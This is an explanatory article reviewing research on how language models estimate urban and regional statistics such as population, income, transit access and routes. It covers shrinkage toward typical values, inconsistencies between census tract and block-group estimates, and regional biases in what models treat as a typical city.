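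In tests on South Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia, GeoReg outperformed other methods in 87.2 per cent of comparisons. A plain regression on all the features had an average correlation of 0.483 with the reference values. Dropping irrelevant features did not help (0.478), but constraining the signs of the coefficients raised the correlation to 0.552. The correlation reached 0.584 when the language model also suggested combinations of features. GeoLLM had too few examples for fine-tuning, and its correlation for South Korean regional output was only 0.10.

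GeoReg did less well where data are scarcest. In Cambodia, putting the known regions into GPT-3.5's prompt as examples gave a higher average correlation than GeoReg (0.651 against 0.517), though with larger errors. GPT-3.5's labels were also less reliable outside South Korea. For population, Ahn and colleagues found that the features labelled positive and those that actually had a positive correlation overlapped by 82 per cent in South Korea, 52 per cent in Cambodia and 46 per cent in Vietnam.

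*Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* gives another reason for caution, because it finds that models' assumptions about how neighbourhood characteristics relate to residents' movements are coarse and often stay the same whatever the city or the kind of movement. If a country's economy doesn't follow the usual pattern, constraining the regression to the wrong sign could make it worse than leaving it unconstrained.

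### Forty-one tasks compared

Li and colleagues compared direct asking with feature extraction on 41 tasks. Of these, 28 are about cities and larger areas, with topics such as air pollution, energy use and patents, and 13 are about districts within US cities. A task covers between 29 and 1,541 places. They used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and scored them by RMSE. For comparison, they also scored a baseline that guesses the true average for every place. These are some of the errors for GPT-4o:

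| Task | Direct asking | Feature ratings | Always the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home value, US cities (thousand dollars) | 24.0 | 184.3 | 238.0 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5), European cities (µg/m³) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Time to drive 10 km (seconds) | 370 | 206 | 269 |
| Rush-hour speed (km/h) | 10.4 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Residents within 500 m of rapid transit (%) | 14.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Residents within 1,000 m (%) | 19.4 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
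| Residents within 1,500 m (%) | 19.9 | 14.0 | 22.6 |
| Hourly taxi pick-ups, New York zones (0–10 scale) | 3.11 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| Healthy life expectancy, English cities (years) | 13.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Asking for an estimate directly beat the mean on only 12 of the 41 tasks, and on none of the 13 about districts. Feature ratings from GPT-4o beat the mean on all 41, though sometimes only slightly.

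Direct asking worked best for home values. GPT-4o's error was about a tenth of the baseline's, which suggests that it could recall many of the figures, or ones close to them. The feature ratings were far worse because a score out of ten for the strength of the local economy can't convey an exact price. Direct asking beat feature ratings on only three other measures, which were COVID-19 deaths in US counties and two measures of particle pollution. All four figures are widely published.

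The pattern reverses for transport. GPT-4o's direct answers for driving time and speed were worse than the mean, while feature ratings cut the baseline's error by 24 and 30 per cent. Its direct answers about transit access beat the mean only slightly, and only for the two longer distances. Llama 3.1 did worse still. Its direct answers were unusable on 12 of the 41 tasks, and its error for transit within 500 metres was 26.8 points, nearly twice the baseline's. A regression on the model's internal states reduced that error to 11.1 points.

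The hour of the day, rather than the language model, could account for most of the improvement in the taxi results. The regression for New York pick-ups used the hour as well as the model's five ratings of the zones. The hour has a correlation of 0.50 with the number of pick-ups, while none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06. The ratings may still help in combination with the hour, since commercial and residential zones are busy at different times.

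Li and colleagues' procedure also favours feature extraction in general. They tried six kinds of statistical model on each task and reported the best result, so when a task covers few places, one of the six may do well by luck. For crime in 41 areas of Washington, none of the six ratings correlated statistically significantly with the crime figures, yet the reported error was 1.90, against 2.35 for the baseline. This isn't necessarily luck, because several weak ratings can be useful together. Still, I would put more weight on the large gains in the tasks with hundreds of cities than on small gains in the district tasks.

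The choice of language model mattered somewhat. When Li and colleagues repeated the feature method for methane emissions in Chinese cities, three other models from 2024 had errors 8 to 19 per cent larger than GPT-4o's. A larger version of Llama did no better than the small one at estimating requests for city services in New York.

### Good order but bad numbers

GPT-4o's direct answers about transit within 500 metres had an RMSE no better than that of guessing the mean. But when it rated public transportation in the same 85 cities from 0 to 10, the ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the measured shares. Both results can be true because answers on the wrong scale can increase RMSE without changing the correlation.

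A regression supplies the missing scale. The baseline's error is the standard deviation of the reference values, and a straight line fitted to one rating with correlation *r* reduces it to

RMSE = baseline error × √(1 − r²)

For 500 metres, this gives 14.16 × √(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 10.4, and Li and colleagues report 10.5. For 1,000 metres, where the correlation is 0.76, the formula gives 13.1 and the reported figure is 13.2. For 1,500 metres, where the correlation is 0.79, the formula gives 13.8 and the reported figure is 14.0. So the public transportation rating can explain almost all of the gain, and the other three ratings seem to have added very little.

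Direct answers can rank places fairly well and still lose this advantage if they are too high on average. Suppose GPT-4o's direct answers also had a correlation of 0.68 with the true shares, and the same spread. If they were right on average, their RMSE would be 14.16 × √(2 × (1 − 0.68)) ≈ 11.3 points. If they were about 8.7 points too high on average, it would be √(11.3² + 8.7²) ≈ 14.3 points, the error that Li and colleagues found. The real answers may have gone wrong in some other way.

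### Whether ignorance is easy to spot

Li and colleagues conclude that it is obvious when a model doesn't know something. Their best example is the value of mining output in 245 Chinese cities, where the model answered "50" for 176 cities and "5" for another 54. They also checked how much the answers varied when they asked each question 100 times. The answers about COVID-19 deaths in Los Angeles were very stable, but those about mining in Tianjin varied widely.

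These checks are easy to run and worth running, but Li and colleagues' own results show that the checks can miss serious errors. GPT-4o's direct answers about life expectancy in English cities had an error of 13.1 years, against 2.9 for the mean. The reference values are for *healthy* life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health. The model probably gave ordinary life expectancy, which in England is well over ten years longer. Such answers would be specific, stable and believable, so neither check would catch them.

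The checks can also raise false alarms. GPT-4o's public transportation ratings bunched at half-point values such as 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0, yet they were informative. Even for mining, where the model lacked the output figures, its ratings of how rich each city is in resources had a correlation of 0.37 with mining output, so it had some relevant knowledge about the cities.

Generic answers are harder to notice when they aren't identical. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, when estimating household incomes across three cities, located the broad rich and poor areas correctly but gave neighbouring areas similar values, missing much of the local variation. A map of such estimates looks convincing unless the reader can compare it with a map of actual incomes.

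Stable answers do not prove that a model knows the facts, either. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) found that more reasoning made a current model's population estimates more repeatable but no more consistent with each other. Examining the model's internal state may not help much. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of that state predicted whether an answer was correct at most about three percentage points better than a method that used only the question, and it did slightly worse for obscure subjects.

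### Estimates from photographs

Some models also accept images, which could make up for missing text about a neighbourhood. *CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 such models on 11 indicators, including house prices, violent crime and mental health, in 17 cities around the world. For each area, it gave the models one satellite image and ten street-level photographs.

Researchers have tried asking the model for the figure directly, asking it for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9, and feature extraction. In feature extraction, the model scores each street photograph on 13 visual attributes, such as greenery, vehicles and sidewalks, and a regression then predicts the indicator from the average scores. Liu and colleagues evaluate estimates with R², which is negative when the estimates are worse than guessing the mean everywhere. By that measure, Li and colleagues' results for transit within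 500 metres would be about −0.02 for direct asking and 0.45 for feature extraction.

Most direct answers and ratings had a low or negative R², and many estimates clustered near the city average. The published comparison omits R² values of −0.5 or below, so the full results are worse. Feature extraction did better, but its R² was still low, averaging 0.14 to 0.34 over the 11 indicators, depending on the model. The best scores were 0.59 for building height, 0.25 for mental health and 0.11 for violent crime, roughly the order one would expect from how visible each is in a photograph. UrbanVLP, a system designed for this kind of task, averaged 0.42.

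Asking a model for the estimate directly sometimes worked about as well as extracting features, or better. Direct answers about house prices had an R² above 0.2, close to the best result from features. When OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini directly rated areas by the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, its R² was 0.465, while none of the 17 models exceeded 0.311 with features. Liu and colleagues suggest that, for these two indicators, the models may draw on knowledge of typical values in each city, which a list of visual attributes leaves out.

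They also fine-tuned a few models to give the number directly. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, R² rose to 0.63 for economic output and 0.87 for building height, compared with 0.47 and 0.54 from the same model's visual features. For population, it was 0.23, below the 0.30 from visual features. Direct asking can therefore work well once the model has seen enough reference values. Much of the advantage of feature extraction may come from the reference values used in the regression, and less from asking about features.

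## Why estimates are pulled toward a typical place

When a language model has little information about a place, its estimate tends to be near the usual value for places of that kind. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The model overestimates the size of small neighbourhoods and underestimates the size of large ones, even if it ranks them correctly. The placeholder answers about Chinese mining output are the extreme case, where the model gives nearly every place the same number.

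A single answer is not enough to recognise shrinkage. If a model outputs 1,200 for a neighbourhood of 900 people, the excess could have many causes, and without a census nobody would know the estimate was too high. However, the populations of a district's parts must add up to the population of the whole district, so a model's estimates for the parts and the whole can be inconsistent with each other.

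### Parts that don't add up to the whole

The US census divides each county into tracts and each tract into block groups. According to the Census Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts*, a tract generally has 1,200 to 8,000 residents, ideally 4,000. The Census Bureau defines block groups as generally having 600 to 3,000 residents. Every resident of a tract lives in exactly one of its block groups.

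Shah and colleagues asked models for the population of a tract and, in separate questions, for the population of each of its block groups. They measured the mismatch as

coherence error = | sum of block-group estimates − tract estimate | / tract estimate

Grok-4.7 estimated that Census Tract 6609, in the Chicago Lawn area of Chicago, has 5,821 residents, and that its three block groups have 1,350, 1,254 and 1,842. The block groups add up to 4,446, which is 1,375 fewer than the tract estimate, so the coherence error is 1,375 / 5,821, or about 24 per cent. Even without census data, this shows that at least one of the four estimates must be wrong.

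The first of Shah and colleagues' two studies covered 30 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. They chose equal numbers of tracts from each fifth of the county's income range, and the tracts contained 89 block groups in total. For each area, they gave six models its type, census code, a short description, a point inside it and its land area. They asked for the population and median household income, and told the models to give their best estimate instead of refusing. They ran two of the models at more than one level of reasoning effort, which made nine settings in all.

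Models rarely give the same number twice, which alone would produce some mismatch. To find out how much, Shah and colleagues adjusted each model's average answers so that they added up exactly, put the observed run-to-run variation back in, and measured the resulting coherence error. They did this 1,000 times for each setting.

| Setting | Median coherence error | Expected from noise alone | Median tract error |
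|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol, low effort | 12.0% | 4.9% | 15.0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol, medium effort | 12.6% | 4.7% | 19.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol, high effort | 13.4% | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| gpt-6-luna, no reasoning | 16.2% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| gpt-6-luna, low effort | 17.2% | 6.7% | 22.3% |
| gpt-5.4, no reasoning | 15.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| gpt-4.1 | 21.4% | 7.7% | 25.4% |
| grok-4.7, low effort | 12.6% | 5.2% | 16.7% |
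| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.4% | 3.4% | 23.1% |

The main comparison was between gpt-6.1-sol at low effort (12.0 per cent) and grok-4.7 (12.6 per cent). Other ways of simulating the noise gave 4.8 to 6.4 per cent for these two models, and no simulation reached the observed figures. For some tracts, the gap was far larger than the median. In one run, grok-4.7's estimates for the block groups in a Douglas-area tract added up to 78 per cent more than its estimate for the whole tract.

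More reasoning made the answers steadier from run to run but no more coherent. Two runs of gpt-6.1-sol on the same tract differed by a median of 12.0 per cent at low reasoning effort and 8.5 per cent at high effort.

Estimates can have a low coherence error and still be wrong. Multiplying the county's average population density by each area's land area gives numbers that add up perfectly, but they miss the tract populations by a median of 62 per cent. For Tract 6609, gpt-6.1-sol estimated 3,218 residents for the whole tract and a total of 3,354 for its parts, but the census figure is 5,631. Across the nine settings, though, those with larger coherence errors tended to have larger tract errors, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so the test is a reasonable way to compare models in a region without published figures, if the region has areas that nest like these.

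The mismatch can also change conclusions. Shah and colleagues listed the ten poorest tracts twice for each of the two main models, once from the model's income estimates for tracts and once from its estimates for block groups. One tract in ten differed between the lists, while census incomes give the same ten at both levels. This difference is small compared with the models' ordinary errors, since the tract-level lists contained only seven of the census's ten poorest tracts.

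### The same area under two names

The second study was ten times larger, and Shah and colleagues wrote down their predictions and tests before querying any model. It covered 300 Cook County tracts with 964 block groups, and compared the estimates of three OpenAI models with exact counts of residents and housing units from the 2020 census. Median coherence errors ranged from 16.0 to 28.6 per cent. In 97.5 per cent of simulations with noise alone, the error stayed below a limit that was between 6.0 and 11.2 per cent, depending on the model.

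In a sample chosen to include tracts with one to seven block groups, the direction of the mismatch was systematic. The table gives the median difference between the sum of a model's population estimates for a tract's block groups and its estimate for the whole tract.

| Block groups in the tract | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-luna | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
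| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The strangest result is in the first row. When a tract has only one block group, the two cover the same land and have the same residents, yet the models' estimates were 17 to 29 per cent lower when the question called the area a block group rather than a tract. The questions gave the same central point and land area, and differed only in the type of area, its code and its description.

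Each model's estimates were pulled toward the usual size for one of the two labels, but the label differed between models. When the areas were called tracts, gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-luna gave estimates close to the count. When the same areas were called block groups, their median estimates were 1,228 and 1,220, close to the Cook County block-group median of 1,218 residents but below these areas' actual median of 1,526. The block-group estimates from gpt-5.4 were about right, but its tract estimates were typically more than 50 per cent too high.

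A model that had memorised the census tables would have given the same number under both labels. All three models reproduced Cook County's exact 2020 population every time, but at most three of each model's roughly 890 tract estimates matched the count, so the models evidently hadn't memorised the figures for the county's neighbourhoods.

### How shrinkage breaks the sum

An invented tract shows why the sums come out wrong. It has five block groups with 600, 700, 800, 900 and 1,000 residents, which makes 4,000. Suppose a model has some information about each one but is uncertain, and so moves each estimate halfway toward a typical block group of 1,200. On a log scale, halfway between two numbers is the square root of their product:

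| True population | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 600 | √(600 × 1,200) ≈ 849 |
| 700 | √(700 × 1,200) ≈ 917 |
| 800 | √(800 × 1,200) ≈ 980 |
| 900 | √(900 × 1,200) ≈ 1,039 |
| 1,000 | √(1,000 × 1,200) ≈ 1,095 |
| Total: 4,000 | Total: about 4,880 |

Now suppose a typical tract has 4,000 residents. Moving the model's estimate for this tract halfway toward 4,000 leaves it at 4,000. The estimates for the parts then add up to 22 per cent more than the estimate for the whole, although the model has treated every area the same way.

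If the tract had two block groups of 2,000 each instead, the estimates would be about 1,549 each and add up to roughly 3,100, which is 23 per cent too low. Whether the total is too high or too low depends on the number of block groups, because the model estimates each one without information about how many others there are. The label also affects the direction of the error. The estimate for an area of 1,500 people moves down toward 1,200 if the area is labelled a block group, and up toward 4,000 if it is labelled a tract.

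Shah and colleagues measured the strength of this pull in real models by fitting a line to the logarithms of estimates and true counts for the 89 block groups in the first study. A slope of 1 would mean no pull. The slope was 0.59 for gpt-6.1-sol, so when one block group had ten times as many people as another, the model's estimates differed only about fourfold. For grok-4.7 the slope was 0.35, so a tenfold difference became 2.2-fold. They also replaced each block-group estimate from gpt-6.1-sol with the value on the fitted line. The sums of these values overshot by 20 per cent in tracts with four block groups and 35 per cent in tracts with five. The sums of the model's original estimates overshot by 20 and 33 per cent, although only two of the tracts had five block groups.

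### Shrinkage as sound behaviour

It would be wrong to conclude from this that the models should stop shrinking their estimates. An estimator that is unsure about a place should take into account what such places are usually like. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, use the standard formula for this:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × typical value

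w = precision of the evidence / (precision of the evidence + precision of the typical value)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so the evidence has high precision when it is reliable, and the typical value has high precision when places of this kind hardly differ. If the two precisions are equal, *w* is one half, as in the invented tract. *w* is 1 when the evidence is perfect, so there is no pull, and 0 when there is no evidence, so the best estimate is the typical value.

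When people judge a series of lengths or durations, their answers also drift toward the middle of the range. Ma and colleagues found the same drift when they asked Llama-4 Maverick to compare the lengths of two lines. They point out that this doesn't prove a model is weighting evidence by its reliability, since any rule that mixes an observation with a fixed number would produce the same drift.

Ordinary regressions also fail the coherence test. To estimate each area separately, Shah and colleagues fitted regressions to the populations of all the other areas in Cook County, using the kind of information in the models' prompts. A regression based only on the typical size of a tract and of a block group had a coherence error of 27.3 per cent. Adding land area, location and community area in steps reduced the error to between 12.3 and 16.8 per cent, close to that of the best language models.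 The regressions' block-group estimates also added up to too little in tracts with two block groups and too much in tracts with five. So the mismatch comes from estimating areas one at a time under uncertainty, and can arise without any fault specific to language models.

The models may even shrink their estimates toward a typical place too little. Shah and colleagues also fitted a line in the other direction, predicting the true count from the estimate. If a model shrinks its estimates by the right amount, a tenfold difference between two of them should correspond, on average, to a tenfold difference between the true counts. For gpt-6.1-sol it corresponded to about a fourfold difference, and eight of the nine settings erred in this direction. In those eight, the estimates varied less than the true populations but more than the models' knowledge justified.

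One simple remedy would be to stretch the estimates back out so that they vary as much as real block groups do. This would make the map look more realistic, but it would also make the typical error larger.

### Making the levels agree

Better remedies use the mismatch between the direct estimate of a tract's population and the sum of the estimates for its block groups. The sum is a second estimate of the tract's population, and it reflects the number of block groups, which the direct estimate does not. For example, a tract might have seven block groups of 1,200 people each, or 8,400 in all. A model that moves its tract estimates halfway toward 4,000 on a log scale would give about 5,800. If 1,200 is the typical size of a block group, the same model would estimate each block group correctly, and the sum would be exactly right.

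One repair is to average the two:

new tract estimate = ½ × (tract estimate + sum of block-group estimates)

The block-group estimates are then multiplied by a single factor so that they add up to the new total. For the invented tract with seven block groups, the new total is about 7,100, which reduces each block group to roughly 1,014. This makes the block-group estimates less accurate, even though the tract estimate has improved.

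A simpler fix is to replace the tract estimate with the sum of the block group estimates. Another option is to ask the model to estimate the tract and all its block groups in a single question.

In the first study, averaging lowered the median tract error by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine settings and changed block-group errors by at most 3.4 points in either direction. In the second, Shah and colleagues compared the repairs on about 145 tracts they had set aside. These are the results for gpt-6.1-sol's population estimates, where an error of 0.18 means a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.2.

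| Method | Tract error | Block-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Each area asked separately | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| Average of 12 answers about the tract | 0.178 | – |
| All levels in one question | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| Average of tract estimate and sum | 0.144 | 0.208 |
| Sum of block-group estimates | 0.129 | 0.179 |
| Number of block groups × model's county average | 0.221 | – |

Using the sum worked best for this model, and it lowered the tract error for all three models, for both residents and housing units. It requires extra questions, about three per tract in Cook County, and knowledge of where the smaller boundaries are. The last row shows that the individual estimates contribute to the sum's accuracy, in addition to any benefit from revealing the number of block groups. This comparison of simple methods was exploratory, unlike the tests of the mismatch. A more elaborate correction, which Shah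 and colleagues had fixed in advance, did not reliably beat the simple ones.

Asking for all the figures at once makes them add up almost perfectly, but the models seem to do this by choosing a total for the tract and dividing it, often in proportion to land area. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers followed land area 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, the block-group figures were no more accurate than splitting the model's own total into equal parts, and in four of five settings they were worse than the figures from separate questions. A user who saw only the matching totals couldn't tell that the block-group figures had become less accurate.

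Smaller hints in the prompt had mixed effects. When the prompt stated the number of block groups in a tract, the coherence error fell for two models and rose for gpt-5.4. Quoting the model's own tract estimate in each question about a block group helped none of the three models tested. For every tract, gpt-5.4 divided the quoted total by about three, the average number of block groups per tract in the county.

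Other research suggests that adding up estimates for the parts can work in cases besides Chicago. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) divided populations into smaller and smaller groups and asked models about each group. Estimates built from the smaller groups often matched human survey data better than the models' direct estimates for the whole population.

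By contrast, repeating the question barely improves the estimate, as the second row of the table shows. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found the same for a much wider range of quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 estimation questions, with answers ranging from tiny fractions to astronomically large numbers. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent.

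The pull toward a middling size accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variance in the errors that a model repeated from one answer to the next. Most of the rest came from errors specific to individual questions. Removing the pull entirely would therefore leave most of the repeated errors.

### What counts as a typical city

In Cook County, the typical value was easy to identify because the estimates clustered around the county's median block group. The prompts included the county's name, and the models had evidently learned roughly how large its block groups are. When a question gives less information about the place, it is harder to predict which typical value the estimates will be pulled toward.

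Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, investigated this by removing the cities' names. They took measured profiles of 2,000 urban centres from around the world and asked ten open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, how typical each would be of what people generally mean by a city. The models rated 40 characteristics, such as population and tree height, one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Data for some characteristics covered only about 350 cities. As in the rating method described earlier, the researchers weighted each possible digit by the probability the model gave it. They call the profile with the highest ratings the Default City.

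| Characteristic | Median real city | Default City |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 110,000 | 500,000 |
| Built surface | 4.5 km² | 21.0 km² |
| Share of land built up | 28.3% | 79.1% |
| Population growth per year | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Human development index (0–1) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Non-residential share of building volume | 3.0% | 23.3% |

The Default City is much larger, more densely built and more developed than the median real city. Its population of 500,000 is the median for the fifth of cities that got the highest ratings. If a model always gave larger cities higher ratings, that fifth would be the largest fifth, and its median would be the 90th percentile of all cities, which is also half a million. The figures for built surface, growth and human development are at the 90th percentile too. The results therefore fit a preference for higher values on all these measures at least as well as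 they fit a picture of a city with half a million people, and they don't show that a model would rate such a city as more typical than one with five million.

When Liu, Zhao and colleagues matched the ratings to their cities, Philadelphia and San Antonio scored highest, followed by Vienna, Sofia and Budapest. Tataouine in Tunisia and Bannu in Pakistan were near the bottom. The researchers then averaged the ratings by region and adjusted them to compare cities of similar size and development. The figures below are in percentile points above or below the world median, for characteristics other than size that the models rated reliably. Scale means population, built surface and density.

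| Region | Unadjusted | Adjusted for scale | Adjusted for scale and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | +14.1 | +10.2 | +4.2 |
| Northern America | +10.3 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Central and Southern Asia | −11.4 | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −17.5 | −12.0 | −3.5 |

Most of the regional difference in scores disappears after adjusting for scale and human development. Northern American cities score highly largely because of their scale, and most of the gap between African cities and the rest is associated with human development. Adjusting for population alone hardly changed the scores. European cities keep a modest advantage after the full adjustment.

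Adjusting for the human development index helps explain the tilt, but the tilt can still cause harm. Even if a model associates the word "city" with high human development and isn't reacting to a continent's name, it still starts from assumptions that fit Nigeria badly when asked about an ordinary Nigerian city. The index also combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so adjusting for it removes much of what makes regions different.

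The models' ratings of how typical a city is may partly measure desirability. The typicality prompt told the models to ignore wealth, quality and desirability, and a separate prompt asked how desirable each city would be as a place to live. Both sets of ratings were reliable in only 16 of the 60 combinations of model and characteristic that the researchers compared. In those 16, the two sets ranked the cities almost identically, with a median rank correlation of 0.985.

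Only 162 of the study's 400 sets of ratings passed all its reliability checks. Many of the others changed when the prompt listed the measurements in a different order. Ratings of complete profiles agreed moderately with ratings built from single characteristics (a correlation of 0.50, over 48 cities). The models are also small. Because the study collected ratings, it can't show that a model estimating a real city's population or income moves its answer toward Philadelphia.

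There is some evidence that larger models give an unnamed place the features they associate with the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people find 150 everyday situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various settings. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closer to their own answers for the United States than to those for any other society. In the fourth model, the United States was second closest. The answers for the unnamed society weren't especially close to what Americans had said in a survey.

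### Invented cities are too regular

Another way to see what a model treats as typical is to have it make cities up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, did this with GPT-4o, in a set of tests they call AI4US. They asked for tables of 100 fictional metropolitan areas with population, road length and economic output, and checked whether these follow the scaling laws that researchers have found in real cities. A scaling law has the form

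Y = a × Nᵝ

where N is population, Y is the quantity of interest, a is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1, doubling the population doubles Y. Roads grow more slowly than population, because larger cities use them more intensively, and economic output grows faster.

| Quantity | US metropolitan areas, 2006 | GPT-4o, basic prompt | GPT-4o, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road length, β | 0.849 | 0.887 | 0.850 |
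| Economic output, β | 1.126 | 1.044 | 1.013 |

The road exponent is very close, especially with the detailed prompt, which gave the model more information about how cities vary in size. The exponent for economic output is too low, so the invented large cities are too similar to small ones in output per person. In the US data, an area with ten times the population has about 13.4 times the output, so output per person is 34 per cent higher. In GPT-4o's tables, it is only 11 per cent higher with the basic prompt and 3 per cent higher with the detailed one.

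Even the success with roads depends on how the question is asked. When Zhang and colleagues described one fictional area at a time and changed only its population, from 50,000 to 800,000, the road exponent fell to 0.682. Real exponents also vary with the definition of a city, so the American figures are only a reference point.

The sizes of the invented cities were also unrealistic. In the real US data, the slope between rank and population implies that the tenth-largest urban area has about a thirteenth of the population of the largest. That fraction was a third with the basic prompt, making the cities far too equal, and about one thirty-fourth with the detailed prompt, making them too unequal. In a separate comparison with Chinese cities, the largest city in a generated table had about 460 times the population of the smallest, compared with around 7,200 times in samples of 100 real cities.

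The estimates most clearly lose the local irregularities that a person would use to tell one city from another. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the share of built-up land in each of 100 one-kilometre-wide rings around a fictional city's centre. In 50 real cities in China, the United States and Europe, that share generally falls with distance, but it often rises from one ring to the next, as it might where a park ends or a satellite town begins. The median real city had 19 such rises, while the median fictional city had none with either prompt. The fictional cities follow the textbook curve almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

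A real city can show the opposite of the general pattern. The urbanist Jane Jacobs argued that short blocks and a mixture of old buildings make streets livelier. In GPT-4o's invented neighbourhoods, short blocks went with more pedestrians, as Jacobs would predict, but older buildings went with slightly fewer. At 52 measured sites in Melbourne, short blocks went with fewer pedestrians and older buildings with more. Fifty-two sites in one city are limited evidence, but the general pattern would have misled a planner there about both features.

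### Unusual cities

Shrinkage affects unusual places most, because the pull grows with the distance from the typical value. If estimates for a typical block group are right on average, the slopes measured in Cook County imply that gpt-6.1-sol would underestimate a block group of twice the typical size by 25 per cent, and grok-4.7 would underestimate it by 36 per cent. For a block group of five times the typical size, the shortfalls would be 48 and 65 per cent. Both models would overestimate places far below the typical size.

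Models flatten differences between countries in the same way, even when they are told the country. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared people's reported life satisfaction with models' predictions from personal details, including country. After accounting for respondents' characteristics, real country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0, while predicted effects mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5. The models predicted effects near or below zero for Mexico, Colombia and Peru, where people were unusually satisfied. They placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest real scores, only modestly below average.

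Eriksson and colleagues found the same pull in newer models. Across 90 societies, their four models' estimates of social norms varied less than half as much as the survey results did. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 situations more widely than the survey respondents had, so a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale doesn't explain the result. The estimates were also only a weak guide to which societies differ from the rest. Their average correlation with the survey across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33.

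With a correlation that low, there is little statistical reason to object to the flattening. If an estimator's answers correlate with the truth at *r*, its squared error is smallest when the answers vary *r* times as much as the truth, which here is a quarter to a third as much. The models' estimates varied 43 to 49 per cent as much, so, as in Cook County, they were flatter than reality but less flat than the models' knowledge justified. Exaggerating the differences between places would therefore not improve the estimates, though better information about the unusual places would.

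Shrinkage can be a sound way to reduce average error and still be bad for a particular purpose. It hides extreme places, which are the ones someone needs to find when searching for the most crowded district or the town with the worst access to transport. The smooth income maps from GPT-5.4 are an example.

Shrinkage can change how cities rank if the pull is stronger for some than for others. This can happen when a model has less information about some cities, because it should then rely more on the typical value for them. Suppose that in a typical city 20 per cent of residents live near rapid transit. City A is well documented and has a true share of 40 per cent, and the model moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward 20, to 38. City B is poorly documented and has a true share of 60 per cent, but the model moves its estimate seven tenths of the way, to 32. A planner using these estimates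 to decide which city has worse access would choose B, although its access is better than A's.

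## What models know about transport and daily movement

Transit access, the quantity in that example, sums up a city's transport in one figure. Models estimate such figures fairly well. GPT-4o's ratings of public transportation in 85 cities, for instance, put the cities roughly in the right order. But a model can learn that Shanghai has a very good metro without learning which line stops where, and even a perfect map of the lines wouldn't show how far people in a particular suburb usually travel. How good a city's transport is, how its network connects and how its residents move are separate kinds of knowledge, and doing well on one is little guarantee of doing well on the others.

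### Planning trips in four Chinese cities

*TransitLM* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six general models know the public transport networks of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. The researchers all work for Amap, a Chinese navigation service, and took 1,000 route requests from its logs. Each request gave the names and coordinates of the start and the destination. Without a map or search tool, the models had to name the line for each leg of the trip and the stations where the traveller gets on and off.

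A route counts as connected if a traveller could get from each listed station to the next, on one line or by a valid transfer. A connected route counts as an exact match if it has the same lines and stations as the reference route, which a real user chose and Amap had also ranked first. Guo and colleagues compute every measure except connection on connected routes only. The last column below corrects for this by multiplying the first and third columns.

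| Model | Connected | Ends near the right places, of connected | Exact match, of connected | Exact match, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 93.9% | 40.2% | 30% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.6% | 83.9% | 33.6% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9% | 72.0% | 23.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.5% | 60.5% | 18.4% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 45.0% | 64.2% | 19.8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 50.7% | 15.4% | 7% |

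The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the reference route for about three in ten requests, and its route failed partway for one in four. The test of whether a route ends near the right places is generous, because it accepts a station up to 3 kilometres away if the traveller is meant to walk there.

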